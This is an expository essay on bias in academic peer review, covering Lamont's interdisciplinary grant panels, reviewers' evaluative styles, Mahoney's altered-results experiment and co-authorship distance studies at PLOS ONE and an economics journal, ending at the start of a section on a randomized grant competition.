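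Someone with a utilitarian style would want the same comparison of towns, but for a practical purpose. He might support the project if its results could help prevent loneliness among retired miners, and lose interest if they mattered only to sociologists. One historian who judged proposals this way compared research on racism to the search for a cure for AIDS, in which thousands of experiments fail but may eventually add up to an answer.

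The student can't revise her proposal to please all four panelists. If she adds nine more towns, she satisfies the positivist but no longer has time for the close study that the constructivist and the comprehensive panelist admired. Removing her father from the proposal would please the comprehensive panelist but take out the part the constructivist liked best. Even if the panel includes no friend of hers and nobody from her department, its verdict will depend heavily on which styles its members prefer.

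A style is broader than a school of thought. Two biologists who disagree about whether pigeons navigate by smell or by magnetism may both be positivists who want hypotheses tested. On a mixed panel they might support each other's proposals against a constructivist's, though they would judge each other's work harshly as referees for a biology journal. Lamont's panels are therefore better for studying preferences that divide disciplines than for studying disputes within one specialty.

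### Which panelists used which style

Mallard and colleagues counted panelists under every style they expressed at least once in an interview. Some panelists expressed more than one, so the columns below add up to more than the number of panelists.

| Style | Humanities (14 panelists) | History (14) | Social sciences (21) | All (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructivist | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Comprehensive | 12 | 11 | 15 | 38 |
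| Positivist | 0 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Utilitarian | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The comprehensive style was by far the most common, appearing in the accounts of 78 per cent of all panelists and of most panelists in each group. No humanist used the positivist style, but 11 of the 21 social scientists did (52 per cent, although the paper's table gives 57).

An applicant's prospects would therefore depend on which competition they entered. In two of the five competitions, none of the 18 panelists in the sample used the positivist style. In two others, which mostly funded social science, 13 of 25 did. A proposal to test a hypothesis would have had natural supporters in the second pair and possibly none in the first, although people with such proposals would also be less likely to enter the first pair.

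A small panel can easily lack the less common styles. If a funder drew five people at random from these 49, there would be a 17 per cent chance that none of them had used the positivist style, 26 per cent for the constructivist and 57 per cent for the utilitarian. About one draw in 4,000 would produce a panel in which nobody had used the comprehensive style. Programme officers choose panelists deliberately and can make sure that different approaches are represented, but only if they know about the styles.

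Thirty-one of the 49 panelists used only one style, but that isn't strong evidence that people judge everything by a single standard. Mallard and colleagues think that many panelists kept quiet about proposals they didn't feel competent to judge, and most panelists said that fairness meant applying the standards of the applicant's field. The interviews also covered only some of the proposals, so panelists may have used a second style on others. The 18 who used more than one style usually combined styles that had something in common, such as the comprehensive and the positivist, which both call for intellectual reasons.

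The comprehensive style may dominate partly because the category is so broad. It includes people who interpret a case in order to explain it and people who aim only to interpret it. Mallard and colleagues tried splitting it into two or three styles, but the results were inconclusive. They also acknowledge that their own paper is in the comprehensive style, so positivist coders might have drawn the boundaries differently.

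Style was also related to sex. Ten of the 21 women used the constructivist style, compared with one of the 28 men, and all five utilitarians were men. If female reviewers gave higher scores to female applicants, they might be favouring women, or they might prefer a style that more of the women used. A funder that records the sex of reviewers and applicants but not their style couldn't tell which.

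### "What looks most like you"

Some panelists openly connected their judgments with their own lives. One of them, drawn to a project on food, told Lamont that excellence is in some ways "what looks most like you". Another liked a dance proposal because of a personal interest in dance. *Favouritism and Peer Review* (2009), a philosophy blog post, quotes several more examples from the book. An anthropologist supported a proposal on songbirds after they had charmed her on a trip to Tucson. An English scholar who had been an elite tennis player at school supported a project on the body. A historian who did comparative research across cultures said he favoured proposals with a similar emphasis.

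Only the historian's remark is a clear case of cognitive particularism, because he favoured a way of doing research that he practised himself. The songbird enthusiast's holiday has little to do with schools of thought in anthropology. Her remark and the ones about tennis, food and dance show that personal interests can make a topic attractive, and such interests might benefit applicants from any school. These remarks may not even be evidence of unfairness, since an experience can help someone notice a real merit.

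Panelists probably find it easier to admit a fondness for songbirds than hostility towards a rival theory. Lamont was an experienced panelist herself and promised anonymity, which encouraged people to speak freely. But panelists also wanted to think of themselves as fair, and could report only the preferences they had noticed. In a second excerpt, HuffPost's *A Fairness Doctrine For Academia*, Lamont writes that panelists' networks and habits of thought may lead them to assume that what appeals to them "is simply best". Panelists who assume this will describe their taste to an interviewer as a judgment of quality.

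Lamont thinks this preference comes from the small intellectual world that a scholar shares with her students, colleagues and friends. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu thought instead that academics promote criteria favourable to their own work because they are competing with each other. If Bourdieu is right, the preference should weaken when a reviewer has nothing to gain, whereas on Lamont's account it should persist. Appeals to honesty would also do little good on her account, because the reviewer is already being honest.

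Panelists may also look for applicants whose manner resembles their own. Lamont found that they gave credit for elegance and displays of cultural knowledge, though neither was an official criterion. *How Professors Think* (2009), a review of the book in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, raises the question of how many such qualities are ways of finding "people like us" and expresses doubt that anyone can settle it. A polished proposal may show that its author thinks clearly or that the author went to the same sort of university as the panelist.

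Lamont says that evaluators "often" favour the kind of research they do themselves, even though they sincerely want the best proposal to win. The opening chapter gives no figure for "often", though a note cites a 2003 paper by Guetzkow and others for a measure of homophily on these panels. De Gruyter Brill prints a blurb for the book in which Craig Calhoun of the Social Science Research Council, which ran one of the competitions, goes further and says that reviewers favour work like their own "much more than they realize". He may well be right, but interviews are a poor way to establish this because reviewers can't report a bias they are unaware of.

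Measuring the preference would require classifying both panelists and proposals by style, then checking whether panelists gave higher scores to proposals that matched their own style. Panelists had ranked the proposals before meeting, which gave Mallard and colleagues some of the data for this, but they say they did not analyse how styles related to rankings. Their interviews identify preferences that could affect a score, but do not show whether the effect was a tenth of a point or enough to decide who won.

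The panelists were not typical academics either, because programme officers had chosen several of them for their openness to interdisciplinary work. Other reviewers may be less tolerant of unfamiliar styles. Panels within a single discipline may also behave differently, because more of their members can claim expertise on the same proposal. Mallard and colleagues hoped to make that comparison at the National Science Foundation. Its social and behavioural sciences division gave them permission to study its panels, but the foundation's lawyers then refused access under the Privacy Act.

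## How panels restrain their members' preferences, and three times this failed

Although panel members held such different ideas of good research, almost all those who spoke to Mallard and colleagues thought their panel had been fair and had found the best proposals. When they explained what made a decision fair, they usually described judging each proposal by the standards of its own field instead of the reviewer's. Mallard and colleagues call this rule cognitive contextualization. A reviewer who follows it can prefer research like her own without giving it an advantage.

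### One standard or many

Studies of old boys' networks had looked at whose proposals won. A few writers, including Harry Collins, who had helped to name cognitive particularism, had considered the procedure instead. They thought reviewers should agree on general criteria and apply them to every proposal. On this view, a reviewer who values long fieldwork has to show the rest of the panel that her standard makes sense for a wide range of research.

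Suppose a panel is comparing an anthropology student's plan to spend a year at a pigeon-racing club with an economist's study of 500 towns. If panelists ask how widely each study's results will apply, the economist will probably win. Under cognitive contextualization, they instead ask whether the year at the club would satisfy anthropologists and whether the statistics would satisfy economists. Mallard and colleagues argue that this stops the more powerful disciplines from imposing their standards on the others.

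But a panel can't use the rule to choose between a good ethnography and a good statistical study when it can fund only one. If panelists reward whichever proposal looks better by the standards of its own field, fields with undemanding standards will gain. In the excerpt HuffPost published, Lamont writes that panelists try to be consistent across disciplines and also to use standards that suit the applicant's discipline. When these aims conflict, panelists have to reconcile them case by case.

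### Switching standards

An anthropologist gave Mallard and colleagues the clearest example of the rule in practice. She had rated a political scientist's proposal highly, although it was really anthropology and she would have given an anthropologist a lower score for the same plan. The amount of fieldwork was too small by her own discipline's standards but "an enormous amount" for a political scientist.

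She had set her own discipline's standard aside, as the rule requires. But her score then depended on the applicant's department, which is hard to reconcile with Merton's idea that only the content of research should count. One could argue that a fellowship is partly awarded for what someone is expected to contribute to their own field, and that long fieldwork may be rarer and more useful in political science, though this might not convince an anthropologist who lost to this applicant.

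Lamont and colleagues quote another panelist who began to suspect that he was scoring anthropology and history below the other social sciences. He checked his scores before the meeting, found a gap that he described as not extreme, and told the rest of the panel. He thought the gap arose because his criteria were partly those of his own discipline. His calculation comes closer to measuring cognitive particularism than anything else panelists told the researchers, but it covers only one person's scores, and the anthropology and history proposals may have been weaker that year.

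### Staying silent and deferring

Many panelists did not try to switch standards. A political scientist who favoured testing hypotheses said that historians' love of the particular made their proposals hard for him to judge, "which is why I tend to shut up on the history ones". When a colleague argued for a project because few histories of its subject existed, he doubted that this was a reason to fund it, but he kept his doubts out of the discussion. They may still have affected the result, because panelists had ranked the proposals before they met.

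Panelists also deferred to specialists. One historian told Lamont and colleagues that she had wanted to challenge another panelist's opinion of some proposals on Russia. She gave way because the other panelist was careful and expert, and could dismiss a project by pointing to eleven existing books on it in Russian. Another historian had worked on the period one proposal covered and could vouch that the project was new. He believed this was why the applicant won. Lamont and colleagues call such deference "blind faith" because the other panelists could not check what the specialists told them.

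Specialists could easily have abused this trust, but panelists generally said they were harder on proposals from their own fields. According to one panel chair, the more Middle East specialists a panel had, the fewer Middle East proposals it funded. Specialists' better knowledge of their field would explain this, but reputation may play a part too, because panelists who pushed their own field lost credibility with the others.

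Panelists seem to have shown less restraint when their own fields seldom won. A historian admitted that he could be tough on American history because history always did well. Philosophy was seldom among the winners, and other panelists described two philosophers as very eager to see it there. If most specialists are strict and a few are generous, a panel that defers to all of them will favour the generous ones' fields.

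### How programme officers support the rule

Programme officers can make the rule easier to follow by choosing the right panelists. One told Mallard and colleagues that he wanted people with "multiple definitions for what excellence is", who could tell a good proposal from a mediocre one in both cultural studies and political science, and not gatekeepers for their disciplines. Officers also looked for social skills. They opened meetings with the proposals everyone already agreed on, so that members could learn to trust each other before they reached the difficult ones.

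In the HuffPost excerpt, Lamont writes that officers tend to invite established scholars and the most collegial ones, who may also be the most conventional. Such a panel may get along partly because none of its members holds an unusual view strongly. It could tolerate every discipline and still have nobody willing to argue for a proposal that most people in the applicant's own discipline would dislike.

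In the twelve panels, panelists openly broke the rule, or accused each other of breaking it, over only three proposals. Mallard and colleagues reconstructed these disputes from interviews with the people involved.

### The philosophy proposal

A political theorist wanted to fund a philosophy proposal. An anthropologist, a historian and a scholar of Romance languages opposed it because they thought it too general. The language scholar complained that the applicant treated the topic as "a kind of universal phenomenon", and the opponents wanted much more detailed analysis of particular cases.

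The theorist argued that the applicant knew the dangers of generalising and paid attention to complexity, virtues his opponents already recognised. He did not argue that philosophers are supposed to generalise, though he did say that his opponents should apply these standards more loosely to a philosopher. He was doing roughly what supporters of general criteria recommend, making a case in terms the others can accept. It worked badly, perhaps because he had conceded that detail mattered and his opponents thought themselves at least as good at judging it.

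The two sides also disagreed about whose field the proposal belonged to. One opponent said she always deferred to people with expertise, but that this applicant was "stepping outside of his field and into mine". She could therefore claim to be following the rule. The theorist was amazed when a colleague admitted to being ordinarily prejudiced against political theory. His opponents felt he was treating them as amateurs.

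Philosophy may be especially prone to this kind of dispute. *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (Harry, 2009) quotes an interview in which Lamont wonders whether philosophers distrust outsiders' judgments because analytic philosophy, which stresses logic and rigour, dominates the discipline. But none of the four people in this dispute was a philosopher, so the panel could not settle it by deferring to one.

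The programme officer called a vote, which was very unusual. The proposal presumably lost, since the theorist still thought afterwards that the panel had decided wrongly. He ate lunch alone, and the officer went to talk to him. The officer conceded that the others might have been unfair to him and promised that it would not happen again, but also said that the opponents had made real arguments and were not attacking him or political theory.

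### The geography proposal and the word "measure"

In the second dispute, a geographer had written in her application that she would "measure" a change. An economist thought this a reasonable aim but could find no research design or method for achieving it. (An earlier paper by the same researchers attributes his words to a political scientist.) A historian objected that the applicant was planning a qualitative assessment and that the economist was wrong to expect numbers. The economist felt his colleagues were accusing him of being a "positivist", which he compared to being called a communist.

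The economist replied that he was holding the applicant "to her own standards", so both men accepted that her standards applied. They disagreed about what those standards were, and the main evidence was one word that economists and historians use differently. The applicant was not there to explain it, and the panel had seven minutes for the proposal.

The panel funded the proposal without reaching agreement. The historian thought it would have failed if he had not "thrown a fit", and he believed he had won people over partly by arguing that funding it was better than having a worse row. That is a poor reason to award a fellowship, even if the proposal deserved one, and a less stubborn historian might have lost the same argument. Afterwards the programme officer told panelists that the committee always needed tough-minded social scientists and that it was fair to hold the applicant to their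 standards.

Lamont and colleagues quote another complaint that someone had demanded numbers from the wrong sort of project. A geographer was angry with a political scientist over a proposal about illness. She thought the applicant was studying how many people said they were sick and how they used this to organise protests, but the political scientist wanted to judge it as a study of how many people actually were sick.

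### The proposal called ideological

The third dispute was between a political scientist and a historian. The political scientist called a proposal "ideological and not objective". Some of the other panelists regarded political commitment as a strength in research, so they saw merit in what he was criticising. The panelists repeated their arguments for a while without finding a compromise.

During a break, the panel chair asked two members who had not read the proposal to assess it, and asked the two opponents to respect their differences. Both new readers disliked the proposal, and the historian gave in for the sake of consensus. The proposal presumably received no money. The extra opinions showed which way the panel leaned, but not whether objectivity was the right test, since two readers who valued political commitment might have reached the opposite conclusion.

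The rule is hardest to follow in a case like this. The anthropologist who rated the political scientist's fieldwork could treat her own standard as a custom of her discipline, but a reviewer who thinks research must be objective to count as research believes the requirement holds in every field. Asking her to judge a political project by its own standards amounts to asking her to approve something she considers unsound.

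Mallard and colleagues take the anger in these three disputes as evidence that the rule exists, because people get upset when someone breaks a rule they all rely on. But people also get upset when they lose or feel insulted. The economist's reply seems to be better evidence, because he defended himself by appealing to the same rule his critics thought he was breaking. His reply also shows that a panelist can use the rule to support either side, depending on what she takes the applicant's standards to be.

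### What the belief in fairness is worth

Panelists' confidence that they were fair is weak evidence that they were. After a kind word from the programme officer at lunch, the political theorist believed again that his panel could decide fairly, even though its decision about the philosophy proposal had not changed.

The researchers interviewed the panelists but not the rejected applicants. Mallard and colleagues tried to explain why panelists believed in their decisions, and did not test whether the decisions were right. In the HuffPost excerpt, Lamont acknowledges that nobody can be certain whether panels choose the best work, and suggests studying whether outsiders trust the system least. She still thinks it is useful for reviewers to believe the system works, because cynical reviewers would take less care.

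### Knowing a field's standards

For the rule to work, someone on the panel has to know what the applicant's field expects. A panel of five or six people covering the humanities and social sciences often has only one such person, and sometimes none. The anthropologist who spoke of deferring to colleagues on philosophy said she could not tell whether those proposals were good or bad. Without a colleague who had a background in philosophy, she would have had nobody to defer to.

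Research that combines fields is harder still to judge. Laudel points out in *Conclave in the Tower of Babel* that it has no peers in the usual sense, meaning people who work in the same field on similar topics. Lamont found that panelists judging such research fell back on the standards of existing disciplines. An applicant who combined art history with anthropology could then fail by the standards of both. One art historian told Lamont and colleagues that traditional art historians dismiss such a person as "a closet anthropologist", while anthropologists often don't take the work seriously.

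Reviewers who work alone have no specialist beside them to defer to, and they may comment on matters outside their expertise. Vallée-Tourangeau, Wheelock and colleagues (2022), in *Peer reviewers’ dilemmas*, interviewed 16 people who had recently reviewed humanities and social science applications for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Each went back over an application while thinking aloud. One dilemma was whether to comment on parts of a proposal outside their expertise, and the reviewers resolved such dilemmas differently. The restraint Lamont's panelists described may therefore depend partly on sitting in a room with colleagues who know more.

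### Rival schools within one discipline

Cognitive contextualization is a rule for dealing with other disciplines, and it gives much less guidance on disputes within one. Lamont and colleagues quote a historian who was annoyed with another historian for asking every applicant, "What's the hypothesis?" Judging history proposals by the standards of history would not have settled their disagreement, because they disagreed about what those standards were.

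Deference could increase the effect of one member's bias. Suppose the biologist who believes that pigeons navigate by smell sits on a panel with four people from other disciplines, and scores a proposal from the magnetic camp one point too low. If the other four score it independently and accurately, her bias lowers the average by only 0.2 points. If they adopt her score because she is the expert, it lowers the average by a full point. They would be following the rule, and they would probably think the decision fair.

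A second biologist on the panel who could challenge her would also help. Lamont and Katri Huutoniemi later compared the American panels with four at the Academy of Finland, and found less deference on panels drawn from a single discipline, where members' expertise overlapped. Panelists in the sciences also paid less attention than those in the humanities and social sciences to judging each proposal by its own field's standards. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that scientists from rival schools are more likely to argue than to make allowances for each other.

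Debate on a panel lets the magnetic camp make its case, but it doesn't guarantee a sound decision. *Disagreement and Agonistic Chance in Peer Review* draws on observations of ten panels at the Swedish Research Council to describe how chance affects which proposals are chosen when experts strongly disagree. If a panel included a biologist from each camp, the decision on a magnetic proposal would no longer depend on one opponent's opinion, but it might depend on which biologist argued better that day.

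## Journal reviewers: an experiment with altered results and 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts

Journal referees usually write their reports alone, so researchers can study their preferences without the effects of a panel discussion. Researchers can also send different referees the same paper with one part changed. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, did this to test whether referees from one school of psychology would judge a method by its results.

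### Opposite results from the same method

Behaviourist psychologists in the 1970s often used rewards to change people's behaviour. Critics argued that this could backfire, because a child who wins prizes for solving puzzles may lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop. Mahoney wrote a paper about an invented experiment on this question. For four weeks, one group of preschool children won toys for solving more puzzles, a second group could play with the puzzles but won nothing, and a third had no access to them. Six weeks later, all three groups could play with the puzzles without prizes.

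Mahoney chose 75 referees from the guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which strongly promoted behaviourism, and assumed that they shared its outlook. He assigned them at random to five versions of the paper and got 67 reviews back. All the versions had the same introduction and method, and none named an author. The first version's results favoured the behaviourists. Mahoney swapped two of the three groups' results to make a second version that favoured the critics. The third had no results, and the last two had ambiguous results with a discussion that argued for one side or the other.

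The referees' marks ran from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 meant rejection, 2 meant acceptance after major revisions and 4 meant acceptance after minor ones.

| Version | Referees | Method | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour behaviourists | 12 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results favour critics | 14 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
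| No results | 14 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous, discussion favours behaviourists | 13 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous, discussion favours critics | 14 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Referees rated the same method 4.2 when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they didn't. One referee who saw the favourable results called the paper "a very fine study", while another who saw the unfavourable results found so many problems that it was "difficult to decide where to begin".

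The error in the last column was an accident. According to the method section, the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Mahoney had overlooked the mistake. Three of the 12 referees who were given welcome results noticed it, compared with 10 of the 14 who were given unwelcome results. Referees may have looked harder for faults when they disliked the conclusion. But the numbers are so small that the difference would not be statistically significant if one more referee in the first group had noticed the mistake.

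Referees who saw no results recommended the paper about as strongly as those who saw results they liked. The gap in recommendations therefore seems to come from marking down unwelcome findings, not from marking up welcome ones. The marks for method are less clear evidence of this, because referees who saw no results gave marks between those of the other two groups. These referees may also have assumed that the missing sections were sound.

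Taking the referees' side in the discussion did not help the author. When the results were ambiguous, referees marked the paper down whichever side the discussion favoured. The version that favoured behaviourism, the referees' own view, got the lower average recommendation, though that difference could be due to chance.

With groups this small, the true gap in marks for the method could be from almost zero to about 3.5 points. Boudreau adds that Mahoney did not report whether the groups were alike, so one may have contained harsher referees. Some referees may also have disagreed with the journal's outlook.

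Mahoney also tested only one school. If critics of behaviourism had read the same versions and preferred the opposite results, a preference for their own school would be the obvious explanation. As it is, the behaviourists may simply have liked reading about a treatment that worked, and referees do seem to prefer such papers. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a note from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read a report that found either a positive result or no difference. Those who read the positive version rated its methods higher and found fewer errors, much as Mahoney's referees did.

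But this preference doesn't fully explain Mahoney's result. The orthopaedic experiment compared a paper that found a difference with one that found none, whereas Mahoney's two main versions both reported a clear difference, in opposite directions. It still seems more likely that reviewers favoured their own side, although Mahoney's experiment is too small and one-sided to establish this.

### A journal that considers only validity

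Teplitskiy and colleagues had far more data about real decisions than Mahoney did, but they did not control the manuscripts as he had. They obtained the confidential files on 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The files contained 24,022 reviews by 21,665 people.

Reviewers for *PLOS ONE* are supposed to judge whether the work is scientifically valid, and to ignore whether it is important or new. The journal is online-only, with almost unlimited space, and its editors eventually accepted 73 per cent of these manuscripts. A reviewer who helped a friend would therefore not reduce anyone else's chance of publication, and the friend would gain a publication of only moderate prestige.

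Neuroscientists disagree about questions that can affect a study's validity. Some think that colleagues who study single neurons miss what happens when networks of neurons interact. Neuroscientists also argue about how far findings in mice apply to people, and the field is divided between experimenters and computer modellers.

In the first round of review, agreement between reviewers' scores at *PLOS ONE* was 0.19 by two standard measures, Cohen's kappa and the intraclass correlation. Teplitskiy and colleagues compare this with an analysis of 48 earlier studies of journal review, in which average agreement was 0.17 by kappa and 0.34 by the intraclass correlation. *PLOS ONE* reviewers were supposed to consider only validity, yet they agreed about as much as reviewers usually do by the first measure and less by the second. If vague ideas of importance were the main cause of disagreement at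 other journals, reviewers at *PLOS ONE* should have agreed more.

### Counting the steps from reviewer to author

Teplitskiy and colleagues measured closeness by co-authorship distance, the number of steps from the reviewer to the author through people who have published together. A co-author is at distance 1 and a co-author's co-author is at distance 2.

Suppose the pigeon biologist reviews a paper by a student and the head of his laboratory. She has never published with either, but her old supervisor once wrote a paper with the laboratory head. She is two steps from the head and three from the student, who has published only with the head. Teplitskiy and colleagues would record the shorter distance, 2. They reasoned that the head of a laboratory largely determines its approach, so a reviewer's tie to the head matters more than her distance from a junior author.

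To calculate the distances, Teplitskiy and colleagues used Scopus, a database of publications, to look up the co-authors of every author, reviewer and editor in the journal's files, and combined the lists into a network of 1.8 million people. If a reviewer and an author share a co-author, they are at most two steps apart. If one of the reviewer's co-authors has published with one of the author's, they are at most three steps apart. But the network includes that link only if one of those two co-authors was also in the journal's files, because the team hadn't looked up anyone else's co-authors. Some pairs that seemed to be four or five steps apart were therefore really three apart. Because the team couldn't tell which, they pooled all distances of three or more as "3+".

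The mean and spread of the distances imply that about 8 per cent of the reviews came from co-authors, 24 per cent from reviewers at distance 2 and 68 per cent from reviewers at distance 3 or more.

### A tenth of a point per step

Teplitskiy and colleagues turned the recommendations into scores: 1 for reject, 2 for major revision, 3 for minor revision and 4 for accept. Across the first-round reviews, each step closer to the author went with a score about 0.20 points higher. But editors may have sent better manuscripts to closer reviewers, so Teplitskiy and colleagues also estimated

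score<sub>ij</sub> = *m<sub>j</sub>* + *b* × distance<sub>ij</sub> + controls<sub>i</sub> + error<sub>ij</sub>

for reviewer *i* and manuscript *j*. The term *m<sub>j</sub>* is a separate constant for each manuscript, which absorbs its quality and anything else that is the same for all its reviewers. The estimate of *b* therefore comes only from differences between reviewers of the same manuscript. The controls were the reviewer's citation record and number of co-authors.

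This roughly halved the effect, to 0.107 points for each step closer. The standard error was 0.026, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect is about an eighth of the standard deviation of first-round scores. It looks larger in recommendations to reject. Co-authors would recommend rejection an estimated 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for reviewers three or more steps away.

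Even so, distance and the controls together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation among reviewers of the same manuscript. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that schools of thought may account for much of the disagreement that others have blamed on nepotism or vague criteria, but their figures don't show this. The study could understate the influence of schools, since co-authorship may be a poor measure of them and editors tend to choose reviewers from a narrow range of distances.

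### From distant reviewers to schools of thought

Teplitskiy and colleagues settled on schools of thought as the explanation by ruling out alternatives. The journal's instructions were meant to exclude vague criteria such as significance, but some reviewers surely applied them anyway. Personal favouritism was less likely because manuscripts did not compete for space, but a reviewer might still want to help a former collaborator.

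The most important comparison is therefore between reviewers at distance 2 and those at 3+, because neither group had published with the authors or had much to gain by helping them. Reviewers at distance 2 scored manuscripts 0.14 points lower than co-authors did, and reviewers at 3+ scored them a further 0.09 points lower. If personal favour were the only cause, the two more distant groups should have given similar scores.

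Shared views could plausibly fade in this gradual way. The pigeon biologist learned her methods from her supervisor, who chose a collaborator with similar ideas. She probably shares more assumptions with that collaborator, even if they have never met, than with a random neuroscientist.

The comparison between distance 2 and 3+ is evidence against personal favour but not against vague criteria, because similar tastes in what is important would also fade with distance. Only the journal's instructions count against vague criteria, so the inference to schools of thought depends on reviewers having followed them.

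Teplitskiy and colleagues do not report a significance test for the 0.09 gap alone. The gap disappeared in later rounds of review. Co-authors still scored manuscripts about 0.30 points higher than reviewers at distance 2 did, but reviewers at distance 3 or more gave, if anything, slightly higher scores than those at distance 2. The later rounds therefore do not support the theory, though they are a weaker test because reviewers had seen each other's reports and about half the manuscripts had already received a decision.

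### Other causes of the same pattern

Reviewers for *PLOS ONE* could see the authors' names, so the biologist might have favoured the laboratory head because her supervisor had praised him or because she hoped to work with him one day. However, *The “invisible hand” of peer review* (Dondio, Casnici and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern at an interdisciplinary journal that hid the authors' names. Across 2,232 author–referee pairs, referees were more positive about authors within three steps of them. Some referees probably guessed who the authors were, but the result makes it less likely that visible names explain the whole pattern.

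Dondio and colleagues also found that people who were already close in the co-authorship network moved closer after the review, and faster than they would have by chance. Teplitskiy and colleagues used lifetime records of co-authorship, which include papers published after the review. When they checked 100 links, about 23 per cent did not yet exist in 2012, so a path of two links had a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.77²) of missing at least one that year. Some reviewers may therefore have become close to the authors after the review, perhaps because they had liked the work. Teplitskiy and colleagues reply that many papers from after 2012 must have come from collaborations that began earlier.

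The choice of reviewers was not random either. At the time, authors could suggest their own, and they had suggested more than half of the co-authors who reviewed their manuscripts. Suggested reviewers tended to give higher scores. Comparing reviewers of the same manuscript doesn't remove this problem, because the author may have suggested only one of them. The regressions don't adjust for it, and an adjustment would be hard to interpret, since authors may suggest people because they belong to the same school of thought.

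Nobody asked the neuroscientists which side they took in their field's disputes, so their views have to be inferred from co-authorship. Scientists who publish together can disagree, and a scientist's closest ally may be three or more co-authorship links away. Such errors would tend to hide an effect of schools of thought. But people who are close in the network may also live in the same country, and the study of physics journals described earlier found that reviewers were more generous to authors from their own country. Shared country could therefore be mistaken for a shared school.

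Better knowledge could also produce the pattern, if reviewers farther from the authors reject what they don't understand. However, *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) reports that a few studies, including a randomized grant experiment at a medical school, have found reviewers stricter on topics close to their own. If co-authorship distance mainly measured similarity of topic, one might expect closer reviewers to give lower scores, as they did in that experiment.

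Teplitskiy and colleagues also had no measure of a manuscript's true quality, so they could not tell whether closer reviewers were too generous or more distant ones too harsh.

A better design would choose reviewers with equal expertise at different distances from the author and vary what they know about the author. *Science Utopia?* (2026) does this in a simulation. It pairs each paper with three reviewers of similar expertise, one at distance 2, one at distance 3 and one farther away, measuring distance only by collaborations from before the year of the review. It compares reviews written with and without information about who the author is and how the reviewer is connected to them. But its reviewers are language models, so the results can't show how neuroscientists behave.

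### In economics, a co-author's co-author got no bonus

Carrell, Figlio and Lusher (2023), in *Clubs and Networks in Economics Reviewing*, studied nearly 8,000 submissions from 2007 to 2018 to the *Journal of Human Resources*, an economics journal with an acceptance rate of about 6 per cent. Like Teplitskiy and colleagues, they compared reviewers of the same paper, but they also adjusted for how generous each reviewer was towards other papers. This adjustment matters because well-connected reviewers could be kinder to everyone.

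Co-authors were about 10 percentage points more likely to give a positive review (anything better than outright rejection) than reviewers four or more steps away. Reviewers two steps away were 2 points less likely to be positive than that most distant group, and those three steps away were half a point more likely, but both differences could easily be chance. Relative to the spread of scores, the 0.09-point gap at *PLOS ONE* would equal about 5 percentage points here. The economists' data make a bonus that large unlikely for reviewers two steps away, since the 95 per cent interval runs from about −7 to +3 points.

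Carrell and colleagues repeated the analysis using each reviewer's distance to the closest author, as Teplitskiy and colleagues had. Co-authors were still more likely to give a positive review, and reviewers at distance 2 were now 13 percentage points less likely to give one, though neither estimate is precise.

These results look more like personal favour than loyalty to a school of thought. The same adjustment for reviewers' generosity might also have weakened the *PLOS ONE* result. But Teplitskiy and colleagues had cautioned that their finding might not extend to fields with more widely shared standards, such as economics. If most economists belong to one school, a reviewer at distance 2 has no particular reason to prefer the author's approach to a stranger's.

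The economists also favoured authors from their own PhD programme by 6 points and current or former colleagues by 4, though both estimates are borderline statistically significant. This could be due to loyalty or shared training. Carrell and colleagues acknowledge that people with similar educations may prefer the same methods and writing styles. They think at least some of the favour was conscious, because their results tended to be strongest for signs of elite status.

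The researchers also had citation counts, which give some indication of quality. Papers that editors accepted from people one or two steps away later received fewer citations than other accepted papers, which suggests that editors were too generous to people close to them. There was no comparable sign for reviewers, since accepted papers whose authors had several ties to a reviewer received, if anything, slightly more citations. But citations partly reflect how well connected an author is, so they can't show whether the reviewers were right.

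### Why recusal would not be enough

Journals and funders commonly exclude reviewers who have close ties to the author. At *PLOS ONE*, a ban on co-authors would have removed about 8 per cent of the reviews. Co-authors' scores were about 0.23 points higher than those of reviewers at distance 3 or more, so the ban would have made a real difference to the manuscripts they reviewed, but it would have lowered the average score across all manuscripts by less than 0.02 points. Reviewers at distance 2 would still have given higher scores than those farther away, and extending the ban to them would have excluded another quarter of the reviews. A ban on co-authors should work better for the economists, because the bonus in their co-authorship network was limited to co-authors, though it would not exclude colleagues or people from the same PhD programme.

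Banning co-authors as reviewers can also make things worse for small schools of thought, which already have few sympathetic reviewers. If an author belongs to a large school, an editor can exclude her co-authors and still find experts who share her approach. In a small school, most members may have published together, so the same ban could exclude every sympathetic expert and leave only rivals.

Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different parts of the co-authorship network. Reviewers from rival schools can tell the editor which of the paper's assumptions they don't share and how much depends on them. This would work badly if editors simply followed the harshest review, and Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025) found in *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review* that editors tend to side with the most negative reviewer. If two reviewers decide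 independently at the rates estimated for *PLOS ONE*, the chance that at least one recommends rejection is 14 per cent when both are the author's co-authors, 26 per cent when one is a co-author and the other is three or more steps away in the network, and 37 per cent when both are that distant. An editor who recruits a reviewer from each camp therefore has to decide which objections would persuade any neuroscientist and which depend on the reviewer's school.

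## A randomized grant competition in which closer experts scored lower

Reviewers who were close to the authors gave higher scores at *PLOS ONE*, but editors had chosen those reviewers, often from the authors' suggestions. In a grant competition at an American medical school, Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random, hid the applicants' names, and measured closeness by subject instead of by acquaintance. The evaluators who knew most about a proposal's subject gave it lower scores than other evaluators did.

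### 150 proposals and 142 evaluators

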